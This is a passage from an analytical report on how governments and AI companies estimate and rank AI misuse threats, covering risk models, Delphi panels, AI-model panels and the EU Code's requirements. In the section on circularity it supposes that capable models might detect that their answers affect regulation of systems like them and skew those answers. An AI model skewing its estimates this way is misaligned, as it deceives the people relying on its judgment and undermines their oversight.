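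The team advises against using its exact figures for decisions and considers them more useful for setting priorities.

### When steps succeed or fail together

The biggest weakness of these models is that the steps may be linked. Suppose an attack has four stages, and AI raises an attacker's chance of getting through each one from 30% to 50%.

| How the stages are linked | Success without AI | Success with AI | Increase |
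|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% | 6.3% | 7.7 times |
| All succeed or all fail together | 30% | 50% | 1.7 times |

Real attacks fall somewhere in between. A skilled group tends to do well at every stage, and a careless company tends to have weak defenses at every stage. An analyst who wrongly treats linked stages as independent will greatly underestimate how often attacks succeed and greatly overestimate the effect of AI.

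SaferAI's formula avoids this mistake only if experts estimate each stage's chance of success for attackers who have already got through the previous stage. If the four stages always succeed or fail together, the right answers are 30%, 100%, 100% and 100%. An expert who answers 30% for all four has forgotten to assume that the previous stage succeeded. To catch this, organisers could ask a few experts for the chance that the whole attack succeeds and compare it with the product of their four estimates.

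Errors can be linked as well. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 22 experts discussed AI risk models. They write that most current risk models assume their factors are independent and that this is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others. Describing all the links would take a lot of work, since five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45.

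Ignoring the links can make the total look far too certain. If ten factors are each typically off by a factor of two and their errors are unrelated, many of the errors cancel and the total is typically off by a factor of about nine. If all ten are off in the same direction, the total is off by a factor of about 1,000. Each run of SaferAI's simulation takes every factor from the same expert, so a pessimist's answers aren't mixed with an optimist's. But it treats the errors in that expert's answers as unrelated, apart from what the benchmark scores explain. An expert who misjudges how useful AI is to criminals in general will get most of her answers wrong in the same direction.

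### Missing attacks and defenders who react

No set of scenarios covers everything attackers might do. SaferAI's categories allow 560 combinations of attacker, target and method, and the team modelled nine. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current risk models give only a lower bound on total risk because they leave out scenarios. This holds only if the models don't overestimate the risk from the scenarios they include. SaferAI's models may overestimate it, because they assume that attackers can use an AI model's full capabilities with no safeguards in the way.

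New kinds of attack are particularly hard to include because the method takes how often something happens without AI and multiplies it by an estimate of how much AI would change that. If amateurs have never attacked a certain kind of industrial plant, the starting figure is zero, and so is the result. The experts would have to estimate the number of future attacks directly, without a past rate to work from.

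The models also leave out defenders' reactions. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and 10% succeed. With AI, they make 3,000 attempts and 15% succeed, so successful attacks rise from 100 to 450. If defenders then use AI to cut the success rate to 5%, successful attacks fall to 150. The same AI progress multiplies successful attacks by 4.5 or by 1.5, depending on how quickly defenders respond. SaferAI made this choice because attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be right for the first few months after a new model appears, but it is a poor assumption for a five-year ranking.

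Even the starting figures will become harder to find, because as more criminals use AI in ways investigators can't see, nobody will be able to observe how often attacks succeed without it. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may then have to rely on trials that compare people with and without AI. Such trials can replace a guess at one step, but the other steps in the chain still matter.

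### Whether the order of interventions still holds

Defenders of these models reply that a ministry often needs to know only which measure would help most, and that models can point to the same measure even when their estimates of the total differ. This is possible because halving any factor in a product halves the result, whatever the other factors are. A measure that halves the chance of breaking in therefore beats one that cuts the damage by 30%, whether the yearly loss is $10 million or $10 billion.

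That order can change when the steps are linked. Suppose 50 skilled and 50 unskilled groups attack a company, and only the skilled ones get past the login page. A monitoring system that catches unskilled intruders once they are inside would catch nobody, so the company would do better to buy improved backups that cut the damage by 30%. An analyst who knew only that half of the groups are unskilled might wrongly expect the monitoring system to halve the losses.

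The reply also works only within a single scenario. A ministry choosing between halving a $20 million threat and cutting a $2 billion threat by 30% needs at least rough totals. Ranking threats is this kind of choice, so models good enough to choose defences against ransomware may still not show whether ransomware should rank above engineered pathogens.

Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing several models built on different assumptions. The analyst could calculate each total with independent steps and with closely linked ones, then with and without defenders who adapt. The ministry can be fairly confident in a measure that ranks first every time. If the order changes, the ministry knows which assumption to investigate.

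### Language models as panelists

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three or four months, and its experts may charge hundreds of dollars an hour. Lorenz and Fritz tested whether panels of AI models could do the work instead. Each panel was five copies of one model with different instructions, such as to answer as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. For the comparisons with human panels, the members revised their first answers after an AI mediator summarised them.

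Because the true risks are unknown, Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on something they could check. They hid one AI system's score on a hacking benchmark, showed the panel the other systems' scores, and asked it to estimate the missing one. Across three benchmarks, estimates from the two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. The estimates were typically off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for an average of the other systems' scores.

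These correlations overstate how well the panels judge risk. On BountyBench, much of the correlation came from knowing that some kinds of task are harder than others, and within a single kind of task it averaged 0.71. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, the correlations on the other two benchmarks turned negative, so the panels were relying on what they knew about particular AI systems. Using that knowledge is legitimate, but predicting a test score is much easier than predicting what criminals will do. The panels were also overconfident, or at least their ranges were unreliable. Depending on the benchmark, the ranges contained the true score between 39% and 80% of the time.

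Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts.

| Human study | How the AI panels compared |
|---|---|
| SaferAI's pilot on malware | GPT-5.1 differed from one human group by 5 points on average and Opus 4.1 by 13; the two human groups differed by 17 |
| SaferAI's ransomware scenario | Close on probabilities, but further apart on numbers of attackers and attempts |
| Ice sheets and sea level | About half the human estimate for 2050 under strong warming; by 2300 the two AI panels differed from each other by a factor of 2.6 |

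The AI panels agreed most with the human panels on questions close to a known baseline, and least on questions that required the most extrapolation from the evidence. Questions about rare AI catastrophes mostly require that much extrapolation. Agreement also doesn't prove that the AI panels are accurate, since the human panels may be wrong.

Whether a model's estimates are higher or lower than those of human experts also depends on the model. In SaferAI's comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave values up to 70% lower than the human experts for quantities such as the number of attackers, and the humans' estimate of how much AI raises total losses could be more than ten times higher than Sonnet's. Lorenz and Fritz found that Opus 4.1 predicted larger increases than people did in the same scenario when the AI was very capable, while GPT-5.1 stayed closer to the human panel's estimates. Since SaferAI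 used only Sonnet for eight scenarios, those results may reflect Sonnet's own tendencies as much as the facts about cybercrime.

Giving one model five personalities does little to fix this. In the ransomware study, answers from different personalities of the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points, and by only 0.5 after they had seen the group's feedback. Answers from the same personality on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. A panel of five personalities is therefore closer to one adviser than to five, and their near-agreement doesn't show that the answer is certain. Organisers should use models from several companies and report the spread of their first answers.

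One clear advantage of AI panels is that analysts can question them again at almost no cost. In the ransomware study, for example, the briefing for the ambiguous question gave a 30% chance that a victim would pay and an average payment of $550,000. The panelists' written reasoning showed that most of them had started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000, although the question was about the size of a payment. With the question reworded, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Lorenz and Fritz also added newer observations to the ice-sheet briefing, and GPT-5.1's estimates fell by 11% to 28%. An organiser could use an AI panel to find unclear questions before the human experts see them.

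### AI forecasters and the problem of circularity

The case for AI panels has grown stronger as AI forecasting has improved. In July 2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* reported that leading models beat the human crowd on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus but were still clearly worse than superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes predictions that AI would overtake superforecasters on a standard set of questions in 2028 (the median superforecaster), 2030 (the median expert) or 2033 (the public). By late 2026, the best models had probably matched superforecasters on that set, and a team of AI systems had scored within a fraction of a point of ten professionals in a separate contest.

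The organisers could check the answers to those questions, but most factors in a risk model, such as how many groups would attack if AI could solve a certain task, can't be checked because they describe hypothetical conditions. AI forecasters can also make the same mistakes as people when they estimate chains of events. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one system that took five minutes to put the chance of US respiratory infections halving by 2040 at 7%, reasoning that several difficult things would all have to succeed. Such reasoning gives too low a figure if the system ignores links between the requirements or other ways to reach the same result.

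Using AI to judge the dangers of AI is also circular because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, the panelists are built in much the same way as the systems they are judging. If AI models share a blind spot about some kind of attack, a panel of them will leave that attack out of its estimate. More capable models may also detect that their answers could affect how people regulate systems like them, and skew their answers accordingly. Human experts are scarce, so Jackson and colleagues don't want to exclude AI panels, but they want people to oversee them. They add that officials may distrust an AI panel even if it is accurate.

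A panel of AI models and human experts would keep most of the savings from using AI models alone. If nine scenarios need 450 estimates, AI models could make all of them, and human experts could make a random 45 of them without seeing the AI answers. If the two sets agree on probabilities but differ on numbers of attackers, as they did for ransomware, the organisers can spend the rest of the experts' time on those numbers.

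## How governments and AI companies choose priority threats

The threat lists that governments and AI companies act on in late 2026 mostly come from drafting groups, committees and executives who discussed the threats and agreed which to include. If these people gave private estimates or probabilities, they have not published them.

### Which threats made the lists

The EU's list is part of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced models, sets out four risks that every signatory must assess:

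- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers
- loss of human control over AI

Signatories must also look for other risks, for example to infrastructure or democratic processes. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules.

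OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower of these two if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make such weapons, and the higher if it can replace the few specialists who could design new ones. The other two concern sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research.

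| Misuse threat | EU Code | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Under research | No threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | No threshold |
| Mass manipulation | Yes | Removed in April 2025 | No threshold |
| Fraud | Not named | No | No |

A company may still act on threats not on its list. OpenAI bans political manipulation and investigates influence operations, and Anthropic deals with other harms through its usage policy. But the lists determine which abilities a company has promised to test for and which results require stronger safeguards.

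OpenAI puts a threat on its main list only if it passes every one of a set of tests. The threat must have a plausible route to severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be measurable, and it must not have been possible with the tools available in 2021. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its research list partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. A ranking by expected loss would keep nuclear weapons on the list and use a wider range for their estimated loss.

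### Who decided

Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the EU list over nine months, with several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and other specialists. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends changes to the framework, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

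In the table, "not published" means that the answer is missing from the document that sets out the list.

| | EU Code | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the threats | Independent chairs, after outside comments | Chief executive or delegate, advised by company leaders | Board, on a proposal from two executives |
| What they had to judge | Whether a risk is specific to the most capable models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale | Whether a threat meets every entry rule | Not published; separate risk reports are meant to give the criteria |
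| Probability of each threat | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| How they handled disagreement | Redrafting; individual views not published | The group's chair settles its recommendations; individual views not published | Not published |
| Whether anyone scored their accuracy | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| How the list changes | Chairs proposed a review about every two years | Review at least once a year | No fixed schedule; five versions between February and July 2026 |

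Anthropic revises its policy often, but not always because its view of the threats has changed. One update in April 2026 clarified wording that readers had found unclear. OpenAI has revised its policy less often. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a new version was on its way, when the existing one was 16 months old.

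The UK's National Risk Register comes closer to a numerical ranking. Officials write a reasonable worst case for each risk and assess its likelihood and impact. Outside experts challenge the assessment before officials place the scenario on a five-by-five grid. The lowest likelihood band covers everything below 0.2%, so the grid, like other risk matrices, can't separate very rare threats by likelihood. The 2023 edition treated AI as a long-term influence on other risks and did not place it on the grid. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews evidence on several kinds of misuse but does not rank them.

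Biological weapons appear on every list in the first table, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the lists have a common origin. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in 2023, 11 other companies followed, and the frameworks then became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. OpenAI also took its rules for which threats to list partly from a framework by Meta. If the writers of the first frameworks overlooked a threat, later writers could easily have overlooked it too.

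### What the EU requires of a risk estimate

A company that signs the Code must estimate the probability and severity of harm for every systemic risk it identifies. It must also write scenarios and model how the AI model could lead to each harm. Both the modelling and the estimates must use methods that are at least "state of the art".

Jackson and colleagues complain that the Code does not define these methods. Its glossary defines the phrase only as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. Best practice means whatever the companies covered by the rules accept as best. Neither definition identifies a method, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts have not agreed on one. A company could therefore argue that simulations like SaferAI's, a Delphi panel or something simpler would qualify. The Code suggests expert interviews and panels as sources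 of information but does not require them.

The estimate doesn't have to be a number. The Code's examples include a one-word score such as "moderate" and a pair of ratings such as "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". Suppose two companies both call a $10 billion cyberattack unlikely, but one means a yearly chance of 1 in 10 and the other means 1 in 1,000. Their expected yearly losses are $1 billion and $10 million, but a regulator reading the two reports would see no difference.

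For each of the four named risks, companies must also set measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They can choose to include risk estimates in a tier's definition. They must consider their risk estimates when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but a regulator could struggle to tell how much the estimates affected the decision.

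OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises how the company complies with EU and Californian law. OpenAI states that it estimates probability and severity for three of the four risks, but it publishes no probabilities. It describes its approach to the fourth, manipulation, as exploratory and lists no tiers for it. The Code requires those tiers, so either they are in the full version that goes to the EU's AI Office or OpenAI has not yet met the requirement.

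The Code could produce forecasts that someone can score, because it requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. They may answer with a probability distribution. If ten companies did this for all four risks, the AI Office would have 40 forecasts to compare with events. The forecasts would test calibration imperfectly because a company partly controls when it trains a model and also judges which tier the model has reached. They also concern what AI can do, not whether anyone will misuse it. Still, the Code requires companies to allow a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments. It lists the past accuracy of similar assessments as one example of what to consider, which companies can do only if someone has compared earlier assessments with what happened.

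### The case for deciding by discussion

Some of the best evidence on attackers and weapons is classified or commercially sensitive, so a ministry can't show it to a panel of university virologists. Attackers might also learn from a published estimate which defences are weak. Supporters of deliberation can cite these concerns, but secrecy is a better reason to withhold estimates than to avoid collecting them. Under the Code, companies must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, and Anthropic plans to show outside reviewers material that it leaves out of public reports. Either arrangement could include a sealed record of each adviser's judgment.

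Speed is another advantage. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", its highest cyber rating. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from a few days of test results and expert assessments. A three-round Delphi study would have finished long after the decision. By 1 September, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), further tests had confirmed the rating. In one, led by experts, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a working attack. Meanwhile, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards.

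Astra shows why companies need to judge quickly whether a model has crossed a threshold. It is a weaker reason to choose the list of threats quickly, since OpenAI had not changed its list since April 2025. Even in an emergency, advisers can write down a probability privately before they meet, which might take a group of ten 15 minutes.

Deliberation also makes it clear who is responsible. A regulator or court can question the executive who approved a release, but it can hardly hold anyone to account for the median of 30 anonymous forecasts. That is a strong argument for having a named person make the final decision. That person can still use the experts' estimates, and without a record of those estimates, outsiders can check only whether the executive followed the procedure. Anthropic, for example, commissions a yearly outside review of its policy, but the reviewers assess whether the company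 followed its procedures, not whether its judgments were right.

The most persuasive argument is that a list only has to be good enough to trigger testing. Suppose tests for a certain threat cost $5 million a year, an attack would cost $100 billion, and the warning that the tests provide would cut the chance of an attack by a tenth. Testing pays for itself if the yearly chance of an attack is above 1 in 2,000:

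$5 million / (0.1 × $100 billion) = 0.05%

Experts who put the chance at 0.1%, 1% and 20% should all want the tests, so a ministry would gain little by paying for a long elicitation to settle their disagreement.

The argument weakens once the tests find something. Suppose the next step is safeguards that cost $500 million a year and halve the risk. The break-even chance is then 1%, so the expert who said 0.1% would reject safeguards that the expert who said 20% would consider a bargain. Real safeguards can also be expensive. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

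Leaving out a serious threat is also harder to detect than including a minor one, because a few rounds of tests will probably show that a listed threat is minor, but nobody tests for a threat the committee left out. A list meant only to trigger testing should therefore be long, with a low bar for entry, but OpenAI deliberately sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get enough attention.

### Decisions that outsiders can't check

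OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its list shows how little outsiders can learn from a published conclusion. The company's 2023 framework included persuasion and gave its top rating to models that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In 2025, OpenAI dropped the category because, it said, persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised the new version's clearer risk categories, while others were concerned. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepted that society had to respond to AI persuasion but denied that this relieved OpenAI of its own responsibility.

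Part of the dispute is about values. OpenAI's definition counts deaths, grave injuries and financial losses, so a rigged election would meet it only if it caused enough of these harms. Other organisations have treated manipulation as a priority. The EU list includes it, Google DeepMind added it to its safety framework in September 2025, and the 272 experts in the Delphi study ranked disinformation third among their greatest concerns. OpenAI now has one framework that leaves manipulation out and another, written to comply with the law, that includes it. The second also uses a much lower threshold for severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

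Testing models for persuasion before release would have taken OpenAI time and money, so it had an incentive to decide that the tests were unnecessary, but that doesn't show that the incentive influenced the decision. The public can't tell whether every member of the advisory group sincerely thought that persuasion failed the entry rules, or whether most of them disagreed and executives overruled them. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning internally, and employees can ask for summaries of its recommendations on particular models.

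The advisory group's structure adds to the concern because OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms, chooses the chair and can make decisions without the group. A member who regularly argued for longer delays might reasonably doubt that they would be reappointed. The board's power to reverse a decision is a real safeguard, but its directors could more easily spot a doubtful one if they saw how the members' private views differed from the final recommendation.

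Anthropic goes further towards outside checks. Its outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to publish their disagreements with its reasoning. But the policy requires a review only when the trust asks for one, or when a risk report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and leaves important information out of the public version. A report on a model that could help make biological weapons might not require a review. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may differ greatly over what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately judge developers' safety arguments.

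Formal elicitation can serve its organisers' interests too, since they choose the experts and write the questions, but it gives critics more to examine. Reviewers of the US government's 2006 bioterrorism assessment could identify its faults because the analysts had written down their probabilities and how they combined them. When a list comes from a discussion, critics can dispute the conclusion but usually can't find the step that went wrong.
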